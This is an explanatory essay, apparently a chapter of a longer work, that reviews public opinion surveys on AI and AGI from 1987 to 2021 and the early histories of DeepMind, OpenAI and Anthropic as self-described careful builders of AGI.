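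Walsh's readers gave a date of 2039, almost the same as the 2040 given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents. He had conjectured that experts who did not work on AGI would be more cautious than those respondents, and the experts he surveyed were. He also recommended doing more to manage the public's expectations, because disappointed hopes had led to AI winters before. That advice assumes that the experts' dates were more accurate, which a comparison of the two groups' opinions could not show.

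## What the public thought before ChatGPT

Pollsters had been asking broader samples than Walsh's readers about AI since at least 1987. That year the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what computers with artificial intelligence would do to society, and 39% expected more harm than good, 20% more good than harm, and 29% equal amounts of each. In spring 2015 the Monmouth University Polling Institute asked 1,005 adults the same question by telephone, and 42% expected more harm, 11% more good, and 43% equal amounts.

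Over the 28 years between the two polls, which included Deep Blue, smartphones and Musk's talk of a demon, the share of pessimists rose by only three percentage points, within the 2015 poll's margin of error. The share of optimists fell by nearly half, and more people chose the middle answer. Two polls so far apart can't show when opinion changed, or whether it swung back and forth in between.

### Thirty years of one newspaper

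In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast, then at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI panel, tried to fill in those years using the *New York Times*. They collected every article the newspaper published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and kept the just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

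Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then read each paragraph. They earned 15 cents a paragraph. Each worker judged whether the paragraph was about AI, rated its attitude to AI's future on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which of 15 specific hopes and concerns it expressed. Fast and Horvitz counted an article as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint.

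Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. AI's share of the paper's coverage was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988, at the start of the AI winter. Fear of losing control of AI grew, and by the 2010s it appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles as in the 1980s. Worries about jobs and hopes for healthcare also rose.

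These findings are compatible because the attitude rating covered everything in a paragraph. A story about a program that diagnoses illness counted as optimistic, and the newspaper printed many more of those than stories about machines taking over, even after the share of takeover stories had tripled.

The tripling is based on little data. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could have set the level for the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz also accepted a label if just one of the three workers had ticked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by reading the paragraphs themselves, and found that 81% of the paragraphs ticked by at least one worker did express that concern. Requiring two ticks would have removed all the mistakes but lost 41% of the genuine cases. If the labels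 for loss of control were equally accurate, about 44 of the 231 were wrong. The same rule applied in every year, so it probably did not create the trend, but it makes the small early numbers less reliable.

A more serious problem is that newspapers report what scientists and celebrities say, whether or not readers agree. As an example of the growing fear, Fast and Horvitz cite a 2009 report on the AAAI panel's meeting, which Horvitz had organised partly to calm such fears. Another example, from 2015, explains what worried Musk and Hawking. Both articles are good evidence that prominent people were discussing the danger.

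Fast and Horvitz looked for the same trend among ordinary people on Reddit, a large discussion site. They trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Posts about losing control became more common there too. When they checked 100 posts by hand, the program's precision was 80%. These results give some support for the trend, but Reddit's users were not representative of the public either, and many of them may have been discussing the same news.

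### Eight hopes and fears in Britain

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel in 2018. A market-research company ran the panel for the BBC, and the answers were weighted to match the British population. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of Cambridge University, had earlier sorted Western stories about intelligent machines into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The survey presented these hopes and fears as eight short statements in random order. Respondents scored each statement from 1 to 10, first for how concerned or excited it made them and then for how likely it was to come true.

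| Name | "AI might..." | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Immortality | improve medicine so much that we could live forever | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |
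| Gratification | become the perfect friend | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | suit us so well that we prefer it to other people | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | enable computers to become more powerful than us | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |

(The percentages count only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10. The remaining respondents gave scores in between.)

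Only two of the eight statements excited more people than they concerned, a result Cave and colleagues stressed. This count is a poor measure of how the country felt about AI, because four of the statements described fears and one of the supposed hopes was about smarter weapons. The largest share of respondents who thought any statement likely to come true was 48%, for Ease, although Cave and colleagues wrote that most respondents thought four of the statements likely.

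The last row is the closest to AGI. Forty-five per cent of respondents were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people, and 30% thought it likely, about twice as many as thought it unlikely. Roughly half gave middling scores to each question. Only about a fifth expected it to affect them personally in their lifetimes. The statement did not mention any harm, so respondents who disliked it may have pictured anything from a machine uprising to a bank's computer refusing a loan. More people were concerned about Obsolescence and Alienation, but those two statements overlapped because Cave and colleagues had mistakenly included relationships and socialising in the one meant for jobs.

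When asked whether they could influence how AI develops, 62% of respondents said no. Some thought nothing could stop the technology, and many older people thought nobody would listen to them. "Who is going to ask me?" one respondent wrote. Others blamed companies that would go ahead regardless, or complained that governments were too weak to rein in the "maniacs" building AI.

### What Americans supported, and whom they trusted

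*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports the most detailed American poll of the period. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe, who had written the reply to Etzioni with Russell, surveyed 2,000 adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018. The polling company YouGov matched the respondents to the national population by sex, age, race and education. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which stopped them from searching the data afterwards for striking results.

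After reading a short description of AI and five of its uses, 41% of respondents supported developing it and 22% opposed it. Support for developing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was weaker, with 31% in favor and 27% opposed. In both cases, more than a third were neutral or did not know.

| Group | Support developing AI | Support developing HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 31% |
| Men | 47% | 39% |
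| Women | 35% | 25% |
| Household income above $100,000 | 59% | 47% |
| Household income below $30,000 | 33% | 24% |
| Has programming experience | 58% | 45% |
| No programming experience | 31% | 23% |

These differences remained when Zhang and Dafoe controlled for respondents' other characteristics, so income alone did not explain the gap between men and women, for example. They suggested that the less enthusiastic groups may have had more to lose, since women and low-paid workers in rich countries tend to hold jobs that are easier to automate. Among the American public, women were more reluctant than men to see advanced AI built, although Zhang and Dafoe noted that some writers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, had described fear of it as mainly a male preoccupation.

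When asked to suppose that HLMI could exist one day, 34% of respondents expected it to harm humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 26% expected it to do good, and 18% did not know. Zhang and Dafoe contrasted this with the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, who leaned towards a good outcome. They converted both groups' answers to a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good), on which the public averaged −0.17 and the researchers +0.08. Both averages are close to neutral, so the two groups disagreed less about the outcome than the percentages suggest.

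Trust was low all round. Half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, 49% had as much in the armed forces, and 44% in technology companies in general. More than four in ten had no confidence at all in Facebook. Asked about managing AI rather than developing it, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about non-profit organisations, using OpenAI as the example. They had to explain to respondents what OpenAI was, and confidence in it was slightly lower than in university researchers.

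In one experiment, researchers showed some respondents a short news article about an AI arms race between the United States and China. An article that quoted Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. Another, which quoted Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone, had no detectable effect. Warnings from famous people could therefore shift opinion a little, at least for the duration of the survey.

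In the most quoted result, 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management, compared with 88% in a 2017 European Union poll. Few people would favor careless management, and the question mentioned no drawbacks, so the result shows only that very few (6%) objected to the principle.

### 2026 or 2061

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54%, 70% and 88%. They combined the public's answers in the same way as the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which they had both worked on. This gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, eight years away, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

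The two groups had not received the same definition. The table sets them beside two other surveys, in which the definition was looser.

| Who answered | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| American public, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median person | 2026 |
| Machine-learning authors, 2016 | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
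| Walsh's readers, 2017 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2039 |
| Walsh's AI experts, 2017 | The same | 2061 |
| Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, 2012–13 | The same | 2050 |

In *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definitions explained the gap. They thought 35 years was too much to attribute to the wording. They also wrote that a pilot survey in July 2017, using the researchers' definition, had produced similar results, with median answers of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037.

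The second reason does not hold up because the definition they quote from the pilot describes computers that can operate "with the intelligence of an average human being". That is much less demanding than beating every human worker at every task, and arguably less demanding than the definition they used in 2018. The pilot therefore shows that Americans also gave early dates for another modest kind of HLMI. Nobody knows what dates Americans would have given for the researchers' version.

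The first reason has better support, mostly from other researchers' surveys. Walsh gave his readers and experts the same definitions, and their dates still differed by 22 years. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a date 24 years later than the American public did, even though their definition was easy to meet. The evidence for a gap of about two decades is therefore fairly strong, but some of the 35-year gap may come from the wording.

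The form of the question may also have made the public's predicted date earlier. Elsewhere in the poll, Zhang and Dafoe had respondents choose from a set of probability ranges, with 40% to 60% in the middle. One of these questions asked how likely each of 15 disasters was to happen within ten years, with each disaster bad enough to harm at least a tenth of the world's population. The answers implied that about eight of the 15 would happen. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had stayed near the middle of the scale, and warned against taking the percentages at face value.

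The same caution applies to the HLMI forecasts. The published quartiles include figures such as 30%, 70% and 88%, which look like the midpoints of similar ranges. A person with no opinion who chose the middle range for the ten-year question would in effect have forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2028. The 54% figure may also be partly artificial, because Zhang and Dafoe's general rule was to replace "don't know" with the average answer, which for this question was also 54%.

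Another feature of the question should have made the public's date later rather than earlier. Zhang and Dafoe gave respondents specific years and asked for probabilities, and researchers give later dates when asked this way. If the public does the same, a different format would have produced an even earlier date.

Technical training made only a modest difference to forecasts. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median 50% chance of HLMI by 2028, hardly lower than the median for other respondents. For 2068, their median was 73%, compared with 88% for the others. Machine learning specialists thus disagreed with other technically educated people as well as with the general public.

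It is also unclear what respondents pictured. Most of those asked which products use AI named virtual assistants, driverless cars and social robots, but most did not think that Google Search or Google Translate used it. Zhang and Dafoe describe the public's early dates for HLMI as "more optimistic" than the experts', although the same respondents were more likely to expect harm from HLMI than good.

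### Europe, Asia and the rest of the world

The European Union's regular opinion survey, the Eurobarometer, included questions about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, compared the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average opinion of robots fell from 6.2 to 5.8. People's comfort with having a robot assist them at work fell further, from 5.1 to 4.2, and nearly all of that drop came after December 2014. People became slightly more comfortable with the idea of a robot operating on them, but the average was still only 3.2.

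Gnambs and Appel suggested that the decline happened because people find a new technology with both benefits and dangers attractive while it is far off, but worry more about the dangers as it gets closer. This theory fits the figures for work, where robots were arriving, but the surveys did not test it against other explanations, such as alarming news stories about jobs. Interviewers first described a robot as a helpful machine that might clean floors or rescue people in disasters. That description probably raised the scores in all three years, and it also means the survey does not show what people thought about machines that think.

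In 2019 the pollster Gallup and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, ran the first World Risk Poll. Interviewers asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people's countries over the next 20 years. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analysed the replies of 154,195 people in 142 countries. Weighted by population, 40% said mostly help and 30% said mostly harm.

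Views varied widely around that average by region. In Latin America 49% expected harm and 26% help. (A later review of the evidence accidentally swaps these two figures.) More people also expected harm than help in North America (47% to 41%) and Europe (43% to 38%). In East Asia 59% expected help and only 11% expected harm (9% in China). Executives and officials were the most hopeful occupational group worldwide, while workers in construction, manufacturing and services were more likely to expect harm than help.

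Response rates ranged from 80% in parts of Africa to 6% in North America, so the North American figures are the most exposed to non-response bias. Nearly a fifth of people in South and East Asia had no answer. Phone and doorstep surveys may also be a poor way to learn what people in China think of a technology their government promotes.

Polls gave conflicting results on whether people in poorer countries were more hopeful about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Among those who had heard of AI, 51% in India, 38% in Brazil and 37% in Nigeria thought it would be mostly good for society, compared with 18% to 23% in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea and France. But in the second World Risk Poll, in 2021, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that people in low-income countries were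 more likely to expect harm.

Differences in sampling probably explain much of this. The World Risk Poll was designed to reach whole populations, while Kelley and colleagues used online panels, whose members in India and Nigeria were mostly young, male and urban. The researchers also warned that respondents on Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will please. Most of the team worked at Google, which had a commercial interest in the subject, but they published these weaknesses in full.

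The most common answer in their survey was that AI could turn out either good or bad for society "depending on what happens". Across the eight countries, 41% of respondents gave this answer, as did 60% in South Korea, which has more robots per worker than any other country. Only about 1% thought that AI would not have much effect.

### Did people worry about AGI before anyone asked?

Between 2015 and 2019, several American pollsters asked directly whether AI threatened humanity. They included Monmouth, Zhang and Dafoe, CBS News, the think tank Brookings, and Scott Rasmussen. Their results ranged from 12% to 57%. The television station KREM reported Rasmussen's poll, which surveyed 1,004 registered voters.

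| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, 2015 | How worried are you that AI could threaten the human race's existence? | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| CBS News, 2016 | Which is the greater threat to humanity, human or artificial intelligence? | 30% artificial, about two-thirds human |
| Brookings, 2018 | Is AI a threat to human beings? | 32% yes, 24% no, 44% don't know or no answer |
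| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Which outcome of HLMI do you expect, from extremely good to extremely bad? | 12% extremely bad |
| Rasmussen, 2019 | Is AI a threat to the human race? | 57% yes, 43% no |

The wording could account for most of this spread. Brookings and Rasmussen seem to disagree badly, at 32% and 57%. But if the 44% without an answer are left out of the Brookings poll, those who saw a threat make up 32 ÷ (32 + 24), or 57%, of the rest. The match is partly luck, since the samples differed, but it suggests that many people had no view until a pollster made them choose. Nor were all the worried people deeply worried. At most 16% of Rasmussen's voters called the threat very serious, and 16% of Monmouth's respondents were very worried. (By early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, the 44% who were at least somewhat worried had become 55%, according to Monmouth University Polling Institute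 (2023).)

Open-ended questions are a better test, because respondents must raise any worry themselves. When Cave and colleagues asked British respondents how they would describe AI to a friend, 7.7% expressed anxiety instead of, or along with, a description. Some of them wrote about machines taking over, but many wrote only a word or two, such as "creepy". Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, and 23% of the answers expressed worry. The proportion was about 30% in the United States, France and Australia, 14% in South Korea and 9% in India. They grouped takeover, job loss and surveillance together, so their figures don't show how common fear of AGI was.

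The clearest evidence is a Pew Research Center survey from late 2021. *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* reports that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 18% were more excited, and 45% felt both equally. The sample was 10,260 people, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). Pew asked the more concerned group to explain in their own words what concerned them most. Of that group, 19% mentioned lost jobs, 16% privacy, surveillance or hacking, 12% the loss of human connection, and 8% AI becoming too powerful.

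Eight per cent of 37% is about 3% of all adults, compared with 7% for jobs and 6% for privacy and surveillance. The true shares must be higher, because people who were equally concerned and excited did not have to give reasons, and a question about "daily life" leads people to think of everyday problems. Even so, 3% is far below the 44% who had told Monmouth they were worried about the human race's existence.

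People ranked the dangers in much the same order when pollsters supplied a list. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) asked respondents to rate 13 problems that AI might cause within ten years. They rated data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and online manipulation as the most likely to affect large numbers of people. A failure of AI systems that killed at least a tenth of humanity was among the least likely. Respondents rated all 13 problems as important, but they considered that catastrophe slightly less important than a machine that harmed individual users by mistake. Zhang and Dafoe attributed the lower rating to respondents thinking the catastrophe improbable. Harm from AI also ranked low for both likelihood and severity in their list of 15 global disasters.

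Those questions covered only the next ten years, so they could have missed fears about later decades. Zhang and Dafoe thought this might explain why the public ranked AI so low among disasters even though 12% expected HLMI to be extremely bad.

Concern about jobs was much more widespread and did not depend on ideas about superintelligence. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 72% thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. Across the eight countries Kelley and colleagues surveyed, 53% expected AI to destroy jobs, 22% expected it to create them, and 52% expected to have less privacy. Some of this pessimism predated the AI boom. The US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about "automation and AI" in 2018, about as many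 people disagreed as before, but the share who agreed had fallen by 12 points since 2003, and many more said they did not know.

Opinions also became firmer when the question named a particular use and user. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of such polls, criticises most of them for asking about AI in the abstract. It cites a survey in which 59% of Americans accepted police using face recognition to look for threats in public places, but only 15% accepted advertisers using it to see how people reacted to advertisements. Someone asked about "AI" in general may be thinking of either use.

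People who disagreed about the dangers of AI still wanted much the same behaviour from technology companies. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 82% thought it very or extremely important for large technology companies to weigh the pros and cons before releasing new technologies, and 81% wanted them to follow a responsible process when developing products that use AI. The questions did not include any drawbacks of this caution, such as slower progress or a rival releasing a product first.

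## How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic presented themselves as careful builders

DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, and OpenAI, which started in San Francisco in 2015, both hoped to build AGI. They were already promising to be careful when Kelley and colleagues asked people how technology companies should behave. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, made similar promises in 2021. All three argued, roughly, that AGI could be dangerous but someone would probably build it anyway, so people who worried about the danger should be among the first to build it.

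The argument has some force, because researchers can learn only so much about controlling a kind of machine that nobody has built. But it also let people who badly wanted to build AGI see building it as a duty, and each company that acted on it added to the competition.

### DeepMind and its secret ethics board

Demis Hassabis, a former video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, introduced DeepMind in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by Hodson based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, describes Hassabis faltering before he said "AGI". The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

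This was a promise of benefits, with no particular emphasis on care. Hassabis had spent a year seeking an invitation to the conference because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel had said there in 2009 that he feared a robot uprising less than the singularity taking too long. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised, so an appeal to people who feared AI cannot explain most of that money, though one early investor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, did fear it a great deal.

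DeepMind's founders differed about the risk from AI. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that theorists could do much to make AGI safe before they knew how it would work. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, said in 2015 that talk of existential risk had become a distraction from more immediate questions of ethics and safety.

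Legg told TIME that he raised AGI with job applicants to see how comfortable they were thinking beyond the technology of the day, so he was testing their imagination at least as much as their caution.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million and agreed to set up an ethics board. Neither company explained what the board was for. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) wondered whether it was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also pointed out that Google might only want a better search engine. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies about the board and received one answer on the record. At a press conference in January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had convened, was "progressing very well" and was internal.

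Hodson later reported that the two companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of the ethics board, so that Google could not take control of it on its own. One source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said that "ethics oversight and governance" had been a priority from its earliest days.

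Because the contract was secret, it could do little for the founders' image, which suggests that they wanted more than good publicity. But they also wanted to keep control of their company, and the agreement served that purpose equally well. If Hodson's source was right about the membership, the agreement's protection against Google depended on trusting DeepMind's founders. They later sought more independence, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

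DeepMind was more open about ethics when it dealt with hospitals. In 2016 it started a health division to warn doctors when patients were getting worse, and Suleyman set up an independent panel to review the work. Britain's information commissioner still found that a partner hospital had broken the law in handling patient data. In October 2017 DeepMind also opened a research unit on ethics and society, with Nick Bostrom as an adviser.

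According to Hodson, DeepMind thought it had to proceed carefully to avoid scaring the public about AGI, and some researchers complained about the layers of approval they needed before submitting a paper. If so, the company was trying to limit public fear partly by saying less about its goal.

### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI announced its founding in a press release on 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the release, which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had written with the rest of the team. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever was a leading deep-learning researcher at Google. The chairmen were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, head of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator.

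OpenAI's founders described a non-profit company that would try to benefit "humanity as a whole", free from any need to make money. They wrote that human-level AI might bring enormous benefits or might "damage society if built or used incorrectly". Because nobody could predict when it would arrive, they argued, the world needed a leading laboratory that would "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. Its backers had committed $1 billion.

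In his blog post *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman recalled asking Altman what the laboratory was for. Altman answered, "To build safe human-level AI." Brockman also described a dinner in Menlo Park that summer, where the guests, including Musk, Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, agreed that only a non-profit could avoid competing incentives and that it also had to be at the cutting edge of research. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic.

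### What the founders wrote in private

Much of the founders' private correspondence became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning a charitable mission for profit, so his side had reason to publish emails that promised a non-profit. OpenAI (2024) replied in March with emails meant to show that Musk had accepted the need for a for-profit company and wanted control of it. In December, OpenAI (2024) published a larger selection under the title "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". PBS reported OpenAI's argument that Musk was trying to help xAI, the competitor he had launched in 2023. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, lists many of the exhibits from the 2026 trial. (The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether the founders had betrayed the mission, according to Michigan Public (2026).)

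The OpenAI founders' emails are better evidence than anyone's later recollections, because they wrote them before a lawsuit gave them a reason to slant their accounts. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

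The founders' emails repeatedly express a wish to counter Google. In November, Musk suggested the name "Freemind", in contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified at the trial that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting human survival above that of AI. Musk gave that testimony eleven years later as the plaintiff, but the emails confirm that the founders were thinking about Google. The press release did not mention Google as a rival.

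In October 2015, Altman also proposed a Safety Board, initially made up of himself and Musk, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. On 20 November he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk objected to other parts of the plan, such as paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock, but not to the consent rule.

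The board was to consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. The veto could therefore have stopped a reckless employee, but it would have offered little protection against the founders. DeepMind's ethics board had a similar weakness. The published emails do not show whether OpenAI put the veto in its bylaws, and the founders did not mention it in the press release.

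| Subject | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" (Musk, November 2015) | AI could "damage society" if people built or used it wrongly (December 2015) |
| Rivals | Better for "someone other than Google" to build it first (Altman, May 2015) | Free collaboration with others, and no rival named (December 2015) |
| Release | Board consent for anything that might endanger humanity (Altman, November 2015) | Strong encouragement to publish (December 2015) |
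| Money | A figure well above $100 million, to "avoid sounding hopeless" (Musk, November 2015) | $1 billion committed (December 2015) |
| Openness | Less sharing as AI gets closer (Sutskever, January 2016) | Less publishing in future, for safety and security (April 2018) |

The public versions are milder than the private one, though none flatly contradicts it. Their claims about funding come closest to hype. Musk promised to cover whatever other donors did not, but OpenAI later said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

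OpenAI's founders discussed the wording of the press release mainly as a way to hire people. Brockman wanted it to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk also wanted it to appeal more to the general public, because he saw value in having people "root for us". On 8 December Musk wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Neither his draft of the opening nor Altman's reply contained the word "safe" or "safely". The published version included "safely" in a promise to make AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

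On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits. He reported that the team felt great and was joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He also suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000, and the founding team members soon received an extra $100,000 each, bringing their salaries to $275,000 plus stock. Facebook had discussed roughly $1.25 million a year with one of them but made no written offer. The mission probably helped OpenAI compete with such sums, but its founders also relied on higher pay.

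### The email about becoming less open

In January 2016 Musk forwarded a message from someone who thought that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Sutskever's reply summarized the argument that if an intelligence explosion is coming, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers build unsafe AI.

Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

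OpenAI quoted this email in the main text of its March 2024 post but stopped just before the brackets. The shorter quotation shows Musk agreeing to secrecy, which helped OpenAI's case, and leaves out the unflattering reason for openness. However, OpenAI also posted the full email, and VentureBeat quoted the missing words.

The founders were also willing to tell the public part of this. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*. Without mentioning recruitment, he wrote that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research in the short term but might later withhold a dangerous technology.

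That September, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk said the offer made him feel nauseous. After Microsoft dropped the condition, he wrote that it was worth far more than $50 million not to look like a tool of Microsoft's marketing department.

### The Charter and the need for money

By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed AGI would take far more computing power than they had planned for, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but did not want to make one possible at OpenAI either. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their decisions. They compared this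 with the attitude of AI experts who dismissed safety because they did not really believe they would build AGI.

In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a three-year plan for OpenAI. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote. To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, and give governments policy advice they could trust. He had often heard that governments distrusted companies' recommendations. He also wrote that OpenAI should "be perceived as" a source of public good for researchers.

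Brockman was clearly thinking about reputation, but he gave another reason for working on safety: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said this privately, so he was not trying to impress the public, but he was trying to keep the support of Musk, who feared this outcome.

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after Musk had left the board. In it, OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity and warns that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

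This was an unusual promise for a company, since keeping it could mean giving up the chance to build AGI first. It was also very hard to enforce, because OpenAI would decide which rivals shared its values and how close they were. Researchers' forecasts in the 2016 AI Impacts survey had shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded, so two honest people could easily disagree about whether a rival's chances had passed 50%. The promise did not apply to careless rivals, who would pose the greatest danger. It might not have applied to DeepMind either, if OpenAI's leaders still feared a dictatorship under Hassabis.

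In the Charter, OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Sutskever had made the same point privately in 2016, but the Charter left out what he had said about recruitment. OpenAI tested the idea of publishing less in 2019, when it delayed the full release of GPT-2, a program that writes text.

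Nine days after OpenAI published its Charter, its policy director, Jack Clark, gave Congress the same message. Clark (2018) described OpenAI's work on powerful systems alongside its safety research, which aimed to keep those systems predictable and interpretable.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the control of its non-profit. The company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. The company had a legal duty to put OpenAI's Charter ahead of investors' returns. In an earlier term sheet, OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

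Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and later obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a more powerful successor to GPT-2. In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that the licence seemed like "the opposite of open". Altman replied in a private message that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that getting the money from Microsoft required the least compromise. His account of the costs was reasonable, but the founders had said in 2015 that freedom from financial obligations would let them concentrate on doing good, and OpenAI now had large financial obligations.

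### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues. OpenAI said at the time that the group planned a project focused less on products and more on research. The group founded Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. Clark and Olah were among the other founders.

Anthropic introduced itself in May 2021 as an AI safety and research company that aimed to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. Its founders said that large general-purpose models could be very useful but were often unpredictable and opaque. They planned to focus on research at first and later deploy the results in ways that benefited people.

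They did not mention human extinction, and a researcher could agree with them without believing in superintelligence, as was also true of the 2015 open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI.

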